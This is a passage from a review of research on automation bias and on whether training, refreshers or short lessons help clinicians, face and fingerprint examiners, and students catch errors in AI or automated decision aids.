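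The result for autism diagnosis looks even more dramatic. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians four real case histories each. For two of the cases, the clinicians had software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had not finished their medical training were right 0% of the time, and those who had were right 66.7% of the time. But the published percentages imply that these figures come from only four decisions by trainees and six by the others. The fully trained clinicians did slightly worse when the software was right (56.3%), a sign of how much chance can affect such small samples. "Training" here again means medical education. Leroy and colleagues recommend training in AI literacy, but they did not test it.

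A third study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found the same pattern with brain scans. Nine readers each read 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI.

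Parasuraman and Manzey reported automation bias in experts and beginners alike, but these medical studies only partly agree. Senior radiology residents and aneurysm readers were almost completely protected from the bias, but the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment still misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Expertise helps people who look at the evidence and have to judge it, as participants did in these experiments, but it helps less when people are too busy to look, as the students in the flight and spacecraft simulators often were.

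Senior doctors differ from junior ones in ways that an afternoon's course can't reproduce. They have seen thousands more patients and learned how some of those cases turned out, and doctors who were poor at the work may have moved to another speciality. The studies do suggest that knowing the underlying task well helps people reject wrong advice, which supports teaching more radiology to those who are weak at it. But most of those people are still in initial training, and qualified staff may already have much of the protection against wrong advice that seniority can give. Direct tests of courses on AI are rarer, and the one randomised trial that Sánchez found had no untrained comparison group.

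### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors who use AI every day may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems help by marking possible growths on the screen.

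In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

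The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They kept doing colonoscopies throughout, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on decision-support systems become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without them. If so, the doctors had lost a habit of searching rather than a skill, and a refresher on what adenomas look like would probably do little for them.

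However, the study was observational, and the patients also changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers could only partly adjust for the change in patients, because they didn't know why more than a third of those in the main comparison had been referred. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

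Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a sign that trials of AI exaggerate its benefit, because doctors in those trials may do worse than usual when the AI is off. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not fall.

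Later studies have mostly been more reassuring. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without the AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. However, doctors could improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that the research team included developers of the system.

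*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers without the AI as with it, and more large adenomas. But it seems unlikely that experienced doctors would overlook so many cancers because of marks on a screen. The study was not randomised, so more of the seriously ill patients may have been examined in the rooms without AI.

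Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so the levels in the table are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

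| | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got reliably worse after losing the AI. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had it. After allowing for differences between the doctors, the researchers found almost no change between the first and last phases (odds ratio 1.03, where 1 means no change), although with so few examinations they could have missed a modest one. The unadjusted rate was higher in the last phase, mainly because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did fewer than 30 examinations each in that phase.

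Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why their results differ from the Polish ones. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the Polish study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

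### Would practice without the AI help?

Several doctors responded to the Polish study by recommending that colleagues regularly work without the AI. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI practise some tasks less and turn their attention to others, and that this shift is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They propose scheduled "AI-off practice" in routine work or in simulation. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees, along with structured tests of competence.

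The Polish doctors were already doing something very similar. After the AI arrived, they did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it, and the fall in detection appeared in those 648. If the fall was real, switching the AI off for nearly half of the work did not prevent it. The doctors got no coaching in those examinations, and nobody told them what they had missed. In the CPR trial, nurses got feedback throughout each session and tried again if they fell short. AI-off practice might work better with such feedback, for example on recorded examinations in which experts have already found every adenoma, but none of these studies tried it.

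Practising without the AI could help doctors keep searching for themselves, which should reduce omission errors. But, like airport screeners who train without automatic alarms, they would get no practice at rejecting wrong suggestions.

Refresher training may not fit younger doctors, because they may never have learned the skills it is meant to restore. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability that someone once had, from "never-skilling", in which a trainee doesn't develop the ability because the AI does the work through which people normally learn it. A doctor who has always had the AI would need the initial training that earlier doctors got from working without it.

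Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2025) set out the European endoscopy society's position on training in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*. They say that doctors should know about automation bias and learn not to rely exclusively on AI, and that hospitals should monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after introducing AI. The six statements are based on expert opinion because the group found no suitable prospective studies, and none specifies how often doctors should retrain. Monitoring would reveal a loss of unaided skill only if hospitals kept doing some examinations without AI and counted them separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend.

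## Does training help people who check face and fingerprint matches?

Unlike nurses who seldom give CPR, passport officers practise their task every day, yet psychologists have found many of them no better than students at comparing faces. Researchers have tested some of the courses that police and passport staff take, by measuring how well people compare faces or fingerprints by themselves. In separate experiments, they have measured how seeing a matching system's answer first affects people's judgments.

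### Two kinds of check

In a one-to-one check, the operator compares a person or a picture with a single photograph, often on a passport, and decides whether they show the same person. Matching software does this by turning each face into a list of numbers, measuring how alike the two lists are, and declaring a match if the similarity passes a set threshold. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, describe its use at airport passport gates, where an officer watches for errors and deals with travellers whom the gates reject. The comparison is hard for people. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, cite a test in which passport officers compared people in person with their photo ID. The officers accepted 14% of the fraudulent documents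 and rejected 6% of the valid ones.

Police searching for an unknown suspect work from a candidate list. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Italian police use. It searches more than 10 million images and always returns 50 candidates, ranked by similarity, with a percentage beside each. The operator looks through them four or eight at a time, can click on any face to see it next to the suspect's, and is supposed to examine all 50 before deciding.

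Such a system does not determine whether any of the 50 faces matches, so the operator has to be willing to reject them all. The operator can choose the wrong person or reject a list that contains the right one. Choosing a face because the software ranked it first would be a commission error. But people also choose wrongly just because two faces look alike, and the software has picked these faces for their resemblance to the person being searched for.

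### Passport officers against students

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested Australian passport staff on a simulation of their own work. Each test item showed a passport applicant above a list of the eight most similar faces in the national database. Half of the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant, typically taken six to ten years before. Each participant judged 180 lists and had 18 seconds for each.

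| Group | Number of people | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewers had worked at the passport office for an average of 8.2 years. Staff in this role check about 60 such lists a day. The reviewers did better than random guessing, which would have been right about 11% of the time. But they scored slightly below the 50% they would have got by rejecting every list, which would have caught no fraud.

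The software itself did much better, putting the right face among its top eight in about 90% of searches in a benchmark test on police photographs. If operators then misjudge half of the lists, much of that accuracy is lost. Real work is probably harder than the test because fraud is rare, as bombs are in baggage screening. By one estimate, one passport application in 400 is fraudulent.

Reviewers typically get a little training when they start the job. The results suggest that this training and years of daily practice together give them no measurable advantage, and White and colleagues found no link between length of service and accuracy. The lack of feedback in everyday work may be the reason.

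### Why are the specialists better?

The seven examiners beat the reviewers by 21 percentage points. They overlooked about as many true matches as everyone else but were much less likely to choose the wrong face. They spend much of their day comparing faces in detail, and some give evidence in court. They have had more training than the reviewers and work alongside other specialists who discuss their decisions. Any of these differences, or natural talent, could explain the gap.

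Talent could explain this gap even if it played only a small part in who gets the job, because people vary widely in ability. Scores in the test by White and colleagues ranged from 20% to 85%, and Carragher and Hancock cite another in which individual passport officers scored between 57% and 95%. The Australian passport office had no formal selection for either role at the time, but people who were good at comparing faces may have been more inclined to become examiners or to stay. Selection can produce a gap of this kind. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) invited the whole Berlin police force of about 18,000 to take tests. Officers who had done exceptionally well on laboratory face tests also did better, as a group, at picking faces out of sets of real police images.

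However, examiners seem to work differently from people with natural talent. They compare faces slowly, one feature at a time, and turning the pictures upside down hurts their performance less than other people's. That looks more like a learned method than a talent. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (2026) attributes their advantage to rigorous training and professional experience, not to innate ability alone. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test recruits on their first day and follow them for years.

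Mentoring may be part of the explanation. In an experiment that Towler and colleagues cite, people who were poor at matching faces became more accurate after working in a pair with someone better, and they kept some of that improvement when they worked alone again. Examiners get much the same experience in their early years, but not from a one-day course.

The benefits of initial training might wear off. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites a German study in which passport officers did better than novices, but longer-serving officers did worse than newer ones. If so, a refresher might restore the benefits. But the longer-serving officers were presumably also older, and may have entered the job under different rules, so this is weak evidence of skill decay.

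### Four professional courses

Towler and colleagues went on to examine the training itself. They reviewed the slides and online modules of eleven courses for people who compare faces at work. Government agencies in Australia, Finland, Britain and the United States ran nine of them, and a biometrics company ran the other two. Most took a single day. All eleven taught the anatomy of the face, told trainees to compare it feature by feature, and included exercises with feedback. Fewer than half stated that the task is difficult, only two mentioned how often people get it wrong, and one cited research in support of what it taught. (An instructor may have added some of this aloud.)

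They then tested four of the courses on 152 novices and 236 practitioners. All the practitioners took one of the courses, but 92 of the novices were a comparison group and took unrelated or ineffective training. Everyone took face-matching tests before and after training.

| Course | Trainees | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students | 30 students | No gain on any of three tests |
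| Half-day course with an instructor | 204 staff of an Australian government agency | 42 people recruited online | No gain on any of three tests |
| Three-day course with an instructor | 32 staff of a British police service | 20 students | Small gains on two tests, none on casework |

The results for the online courses were 33 to 111 times more likely if the courses did nothing than if they worked. For the half-day course, they were 5 to 14 times more likely, which is weaker but still clear evidence against it. Its comparison group differed from the trainees in age and occupation, but this is unlikely to have hidden a large gain.

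After the half-day course, 93% of the trainees believed they had become more accurate. So did 31% of the comparison group, who had taken a course on resolving conflicts.

The three-day course introduced police staff to the feature-by-feature method that specialist examiners use. Trainees improved on a standard test that uses good studio photographs taken on the same day, reaching 93% (partial eta squared 0.09). They also improved on a test in which some of the faces were upside down (0.08), although the researchers had not planned to look for that gain. They did not improve on pairs like those in police work, such as a mugshot beside a frame from a security camera. They scored 72% on these pairs after the course, and the students in the comparison group scored 71%. The low quality of these pictures may have hidden the details that the method depends on.

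The course also did not give trainees the two habits that distinguish examiners. Their ratings of how similar individual features looked were no better at predicting whether two faces matched, and turning faces upside down affected them as much as it affected the students. Officers trained in a three-day police course in the 1970s did no better than untrained people on any test.

More recent findings are broadly similar. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, a 2026 paper on face matching, describes courses lasting hours or days as producing a gain of around 6% or none.

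### The nearest thing to a refresher

Of the 204 people on the half-day course, 105 had already had some training in comparing faces. For them the course was a refresher, or close to one, so this is the most direct evidence on the value of repeating such a course.

Towler and colleagues wondered whether earlier training had hidden a benefit, because people who already knew the material had less to gain. They repeated the analysis with only the 99 first-timers and again found no improvement. Since neither the whole group nor the first-timers improved, the 105 people who had trained before are unlikely to have gained much. This evidence is limited because nobody assigned people to have earlier training or not, and the earlier courses may have been different or taken place many years before.

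If the first course didn't raise people's accuracy, a refresher has no improvement to restore, and repeating the course every year only uses more working time. An agency would therefore benefit from testing whether its initial course works before deciding how often staff should retake it.

We don't know how long any benefit lasts. The students took their tests in the same session as the training, and the police staff, who made small gains, took theirs the day after their three-day course ended.

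### Six minutes on ears and scars

A much shorter lesson did better, at least with novices. It was based on an earlier experiment in which examiners and novices rated how similar 11 features looked in pairs of faces before deciding whether each pair matched. Among the examiners' ratings, those for the ears and for facial marks such as scars, moles and freckles best predicted the right answer. The novices thought these features only moderately useful and paid more attention to the eyes and the shape of the face.

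Towler, Keshwa and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy*, turned this finding into a set of slides that took about six minutes to read. One group was taught to rely on the ears and facial marks. A second group was taught with similar slides to rely on the mouth and face shape, which had been poor guides. A third group read about resolving conflicts. In the first experiment, with 60 students, only the group taught about ears and marks improved (partial eta squared 0.15 for the difference between the groups). The second experiment, with 121 people recruited online, used the same studio photographs on which the police trainees had improved.

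| What people learned to rely on | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ears and facial marks | 81% | 86% |
| Mouth and face shape | 81% | 74% |
| Nothing about faces | 79% | 76% |

The five-point gain, reported as 6% of the starting score, is about half of examiners' advantage over novices. It came from pairs that showed different people, and in a signal detection analysis, it reflected better sensitivity rather than greater caution.

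The second row of the table shows that a course can do harm if it teaches the wrong features. People who learned to rely on them got worse, and 86% of those people thought they had improved. The same lesson made no difference in the first experiment, so the harm may not be consistent. Many professional courses teach trainees to sort features into types, such as round or square faces, but earlier research found that sorting by face shape doesn't help.

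Towler and colleagues suggest that half a day of training failed where six minutes succeeded because professional courses tell people to compare features without saying which ones matter most. International guidelines encourage this by calling for a thorough description of the whole face. Experienced staff may also have less to learn than novices, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the one-hour courses failed with students.

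The lesson is still far from proven as a refresher. None of the participants in these experiments compared faces for a living, and all of them took the second test immediately after the slides. When one picture in a pair was of low quality, participants got better at recognizing that two faces belonged to different people, but their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. The experiments also used pairs, and choosing among 50 lookalikes may require more than this lesson teaches.

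### Rare details in fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners make mistakes too, with error rates between about 9% and 35% in comparison tests, depending on the difficulty of the prints. *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners* (2022) reports on a short lesson in using rare features to compare prints. Many prints contain places where a ridge splits in two, so finding one in both prints is weak evidence that they match. A "lake", where a ridge splits and rejoins around a small gap, is rarer, so two prints that share one are more likely to come from the same finger.

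In the first of three experiments, 99 novices compared pairs of prints before and after either this lesson on rare features, which took about five and a half minutes, or one on resolving conflicts. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.84 to 1.01 in the rare-features group and fell from 0.47 to 0.28 in the other group. The rare-features group also became more inclined to say that two prints came from different people, with the criterion (c) moving from −0.08 to 0.08.

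This effect is modest, and the comparison exaggerates it. About half of the difference between the groups came from the untrained people getting worse, perhaps through tiredness or distraction, and the trained group had started well ahead. The lesson also covered rare facial features, including moles, scars and crooked noses, but did not single out the ears, and it did not improve face matching. The lesson on ears and facial marks did, although it was assessed with a different face test. The contrast suggests that small changes in content may decide whether such training works.

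The third experiment is more relevant to refresher training because it included practising fingerprint examiners, who also improved after a few minutes of instruction. It shows that experienced staff can still learn something useful from a short lesson, though for many of them the material may have been new rather than a reminder.

### How the machine's answer changes people's judgement

In all of these training experiments, people compared images without seeing a matching system's result. At work, many of them would see that result first. Howard and colleagues had volunteers judge pairs of faces after learning what an earlier judge had decided, and measured which part of their judgement this information affected. The earlier decisions, given as "same person" or "different people", were right for half of the pairs.

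| | Told "same person" | Told "different people" | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True matches accepted | 72% | 66% | 70% |
| Non-matches accepted | 25% | 17% | 19% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.39 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The label shifted people's criterion but did not reliably change their sensitivity, so they had apparently not stopped looking at the pictures. (Sensitivity was a little lower after "same person", and with only 12 pairs each, a small loss could have escaped notice.)

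Lessons on comparing ears or fingerprint ridges aim to improve sensitivity, the ability to tell matches from non-matches. The machine's answer affects the criterion, which is how much evidence a person needs before calling a match. Someone who has become better at comparing faces will make fewer errors overall but may be swayed by the machine's answer as much as before.

People are sometimes right to lean towards the system's label. When the system is nearly always right, they should demand much less evidence to agree with it than to overrule it. Labels that are right only half the time contain no information, so people should ignore them.

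### Can an operator be too wary?

Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments in which people first matched faces alone and then saw the answers of a simulated system, whose performance was based on that of a real one. When the system was more than 90% accurate, it improved people's performance by 0.73 to 1.46 standard deviations. In the first two experiments, average accuracy rose from 76% alone to 85% with the system's help.

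But the system alone was right on 97.6% of those pairs. In every experiment, people who used an accurate system did worse than if they had accepted all of its answers. They overruled many of its correct answers and accepted many of its wrong ones. This happened even when the researchers placed the system's errors on pairs that people usually found easy.

Signal detection theory can show how often an operator should overrule such a system. Suppose that it is right 95% of the time and that half of the pairs are matches. When the system answers "match", the odds that it is right are 19 to 1 before the operator has looked at anything. The criterion that then produces the fewest errors is:

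c = −ln(19) ÷ d′

An operator with a d′ of 1.4, who would get about 76% right alone, should set the criterion at −2.1 and overrule "match" only if the faces look extremely different. For an operator with a d′ of 2.8, who would get about 92% right alone, the best criterion is −1.05. (After the answer "different", the best criteria are +2.1 and +1.05.) The table shows the expected results for 1,000 pairs, including a case in which the less skilled operator is wary enough to catch half of the system's errors.

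| Operator | System's errors caught (of 50) | Correct answers overruled (of 950) | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| d′ of 1.4, best criterion | 4 | 2 | 48 |
| d′ of 1.4, more wary | 25 | 77 | 102 |
| d′ of 2.8, best criterion | 32 | 7 | 25 |

If a course only made the first kind of operator more suspicious, the operator would catch 21 more of the system's errors, but the total number of errors would double. Doubling the operator's skill would nearly halve the total, but no course described above has come close to doing that. The six-minute lesson, for example, raised d′ from roughly 1.8 to 2.2. The calculation also overstates how well operators would do, because it assumes that people find the system's errors no harder than other pairs, whereas people and software tend to struggle with the same faces.

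It also counts all errors equally. A police force that mainly fears false matches would want its staff to be wary of the system's "match" answers in particular, rather than of the system in general.

A follow-up experiment with 160 people compared those who said beforehand that they trusted a 95% accurate system with those who did not. Both groups did better with the system than alone, by a median of 10 percentage points for the 130 who trusted it and 6.25 for the other 30. But on the pairs that the system got wrong, people who trusted it judged 53% correctly, compared with 67% for those who did not. Fifteen of the 160 got every answer right. The people who did best with the system tended to be good at matching faces and also to trust it.

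Nobody in this experiment had training that changed their trust, so it can't show that teaching distrust would do harm. The link between trust and performance may not be general either. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people's answers to a questionnaire on trust in AI were unrelated to how well they did with a system's help. But only 56 people took the questionnaire, which covered AI in general and was given after the task.

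People's confidence in their own ability may matter as much. In the follow-up experiment, people who trusted the system more than themselves made better use of it (correlation 0.32). After the half-day course, 93% of trainees were convinced that they had improved when they had not. If that extra confidence led them to overrule a good system more often, the course could do harm.

### When nearly everyone is genuine

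Most experiments use equal numbers of matches and mismatches, but very few travellers carry someone else's passport. In one earlier study, people missed about a quarter of the mismatches when these made up 50% of the pairs, and nearly half when they made up 10%.

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* tested people with a real matching system under these conditions. Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatches. They judged each pair first without help and then again with the system's answer. The system was right every time, and participants knew it had scored above 99.9% on similar tests. Its answers improved their sensitivity, but nobody scored 100%, which they could have done by always agreeing with it. Because the system made no errors, the experiment can't show how often participants would have caught one.

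One group saw a similarity score and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups became equally good at telling faces apart. But people who saw only the one-word answer became readier to say "match", even in judgements they made before the system answered. Most of this shift happened within the first 40 pairs. People who saw the score shifted more slowly, and were more cautious when the score was close to the system's threshold. The two groups took part in separate, consecutive experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed.

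A shift this quick is a problem for refresher training. In a typical classroom exercise, as in the tests that Towler and colleagues used, half of the pairs show different people, so trainees may well leave more inclined to suspect a mismatch. Back at work, nearly every pair matches and the machine keeps confirming it. If 40 pairs are enough to shift people's criterion, any caution they gained from the course could be gone within a morning.

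## Has training reduced errors with current AI tools?

Courses in face and fingerprint matching teach people to judge the evidence for themselves. As chatbots have spread through hospitals and schools, researchers have begun to test lessons about the AI instead. Some cover AI in general, some let people practice questioning its answers, and others describe the cases a particular tool tends to get wrong. Most recent studies use large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. These models generate text by predicting what comes next, and their wrong answers can be as fluent as their right ones.

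### Physicians with 20 hours of training

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output. The training had to include hands-on practice, according to *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, FindATrial's summary of the trial's registration.

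In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. The table shows the results.

| | All advice correct | Advice wrong in three of six cases |
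|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 and 18.3 percentage points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gaps in the other three cases were about twice as large, roughly 28 and 37 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The others can't have been misled by advice they never read, so the effect on those who read it was probably even larger.

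Physicians in the trial still made errors after a fairly long course. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. Every physician also had ChatGPT's help, so part of the gap may come from losing three good recommendations, as in the mammography experiment.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians who had received AI training. Physicians who also saw a colour-coded rating of each recommendation and a note on ChatGPT's usual accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). So the trained physicians were still making some errors that on-screen cues could prevent.

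Medical students had similar trouble after a shorter lesson. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those who stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether their answers were better as a result. This study had no untrained group either.

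People can also study the underlying task and still follow wrong advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, gave 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online a short module on how to praise pupils effectively. Participants then judged examples of praise with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the online recruits 75.5%. Without an AI label, they got 52% and 54% of similar examples wrong, respectively, so the task was already hard and the AI's mistakes made it harder. The tutors resisted wrong advice somewhat better, but they also overruled more correct advice and were slightly less accurate overall.

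### Short lessons on how AI works

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen of them, assigned at random, spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a brief introduction.

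Immediately afterwards, the students tried eight mathematics puzzles. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and four of these solutions were wrong. The students could adopt ChatGPT's solution or choose their own answer. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| | Full lesson | Brief introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Correct advice rejected | 37% | 19% |
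| Bad decisions about the advice (of eight) | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The small drop in overreliance could easily be due to chance, but the rise in underreliance was statistically significant (p = 0.025). The lesson seems to have made students more willing to reject advice without helping them choose which advice to reject. A rough signal detection calculation from these averages is consistent with this, as the students' criterion for accepting advice rose from about −0.5 to −0.15 while their sensitivity to whether the advice was right fell from about 0.7 to 0.4. With so few students, the fall in sensitivity may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement.

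The experiment probably exaggerates how often rejecting correct advice leads to a wrong answer. When a student rejected ChatGPT's answer, it disappeared from the options, so anyone who rejected a correct answer was certain to get the puzzle wrong. Outside the experiment, a student could reject ChatGPT's answer, work through the puzzle and still arrive at the same answer.

The text may also have failed to get its main point across. Students who read it felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not reliably about its risks and limits. It is also unclear whether telling them to slow down would have helped. Students who took longer over wrong advice tended to accept less of it (correlation −0.41), but those who took longer over correct advice also tended to reject more of it (0.35).

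Puppart and Aru cite two earlier studies with more encouraging results. In Chiang and Yin (2021), people relied less on wrong advice after reading a short text warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. In Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. The results may differ because the earlier studies used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT. Chiang and Yin's warning also described a situation in which to be careful, while the Estonian text covered ChatGPT's limits more broadly. The half-day course on faces was similarly broad, and taught people to compare every feature without saying which ones mattered.

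Simply urging people to be suspicious doesn't seem to work. In two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified images with advice from an AI, and the quality of the advice declined over time. Even then, urging people to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse, according to TRR 318, the researchers' German research group.

### Practice in questioning the answers

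In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) describe a longer and more practical lesson, a two-hour workshop they ran at a French school for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned how language models generate text and why they make mistakes. They then practised in small groups by predicting whether a prompt (the instruction typed into a chatbot) would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt if necessary.

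Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
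| Average final score (of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils rejected more of the bad prompts and about as many of the good ones, which looks more like selectiveness than general suspicion. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. But they were not reliably better at telling good prompts from bad ones (d′ of 0.53 against 0.28), and the gain in the final score was small.

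School timetables decided who attended, so the workshop classes may have been better at science already. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. Practice also can't fully explain why the French study had a better result than the Estonian one, because the two differ in many other ways. For example, the French pupils had about 30 times as much teaching. The study still gives some reason to prefer practice to reading. It also gives a reason to distrust questionnaires, because pupils' own accounts of how well they understood AI and monitored their thinking did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they scored.

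Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, had participants judge how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. The training first made them work properly, by collecting a lot of evidence and using the aid often. Once they were free to choose, they collected less evidence and used the aid less than the training had required, but they still did better than in trials without it.

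Some of that improvement may come from having the aid rather than from the training, because the comparison is with unaided work, not with people who had the aid but no training. The drop in evidence is still relevant to refreshers, because people had just experienced a better way of working, and part of the habit lapsed as soon as it became optional, within the same experiment. A supervisor who watches staff follow the full procedure during a course may see more checking than those staff will do the next day.

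### Teaching people where a tool goes wrong

Neither the workshop nor the ship training taught people which cases their tool was likely to get wrong. Hussein Mozannar and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have tried to teach this systematically. Their first method, described in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), was based on the assumption that people judge a new case by remembering similar ones. If so, a small set of well-chosen examples should teach them when to defer to the AI and when to rely on themselves.

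An online experiment tested this with 150 people who answered questions about short passages of text. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty people worked through nine examples chosen by the new method, learned after each one whether they and the AI had been right, and wrote down a rule for similar cases. They then answered 15 more questions without feedback, with their own rules still on the screen.

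People who had lessons scored 58.2 out of 100 on average, against 57.6 for people who had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before deciding. The score measures how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. The trained group did better than the untrained group when they answered for themselves but worse when they left the question to the AI. Only half of the trained group had worked out the right rules, such as that the AI was good at one topic and bad at another. That half scored 62.8 and the rest 53.5, though more careful people may have been better at both working out the rules and answering the questions. Even people who had written down the right rule often failed to follow it.

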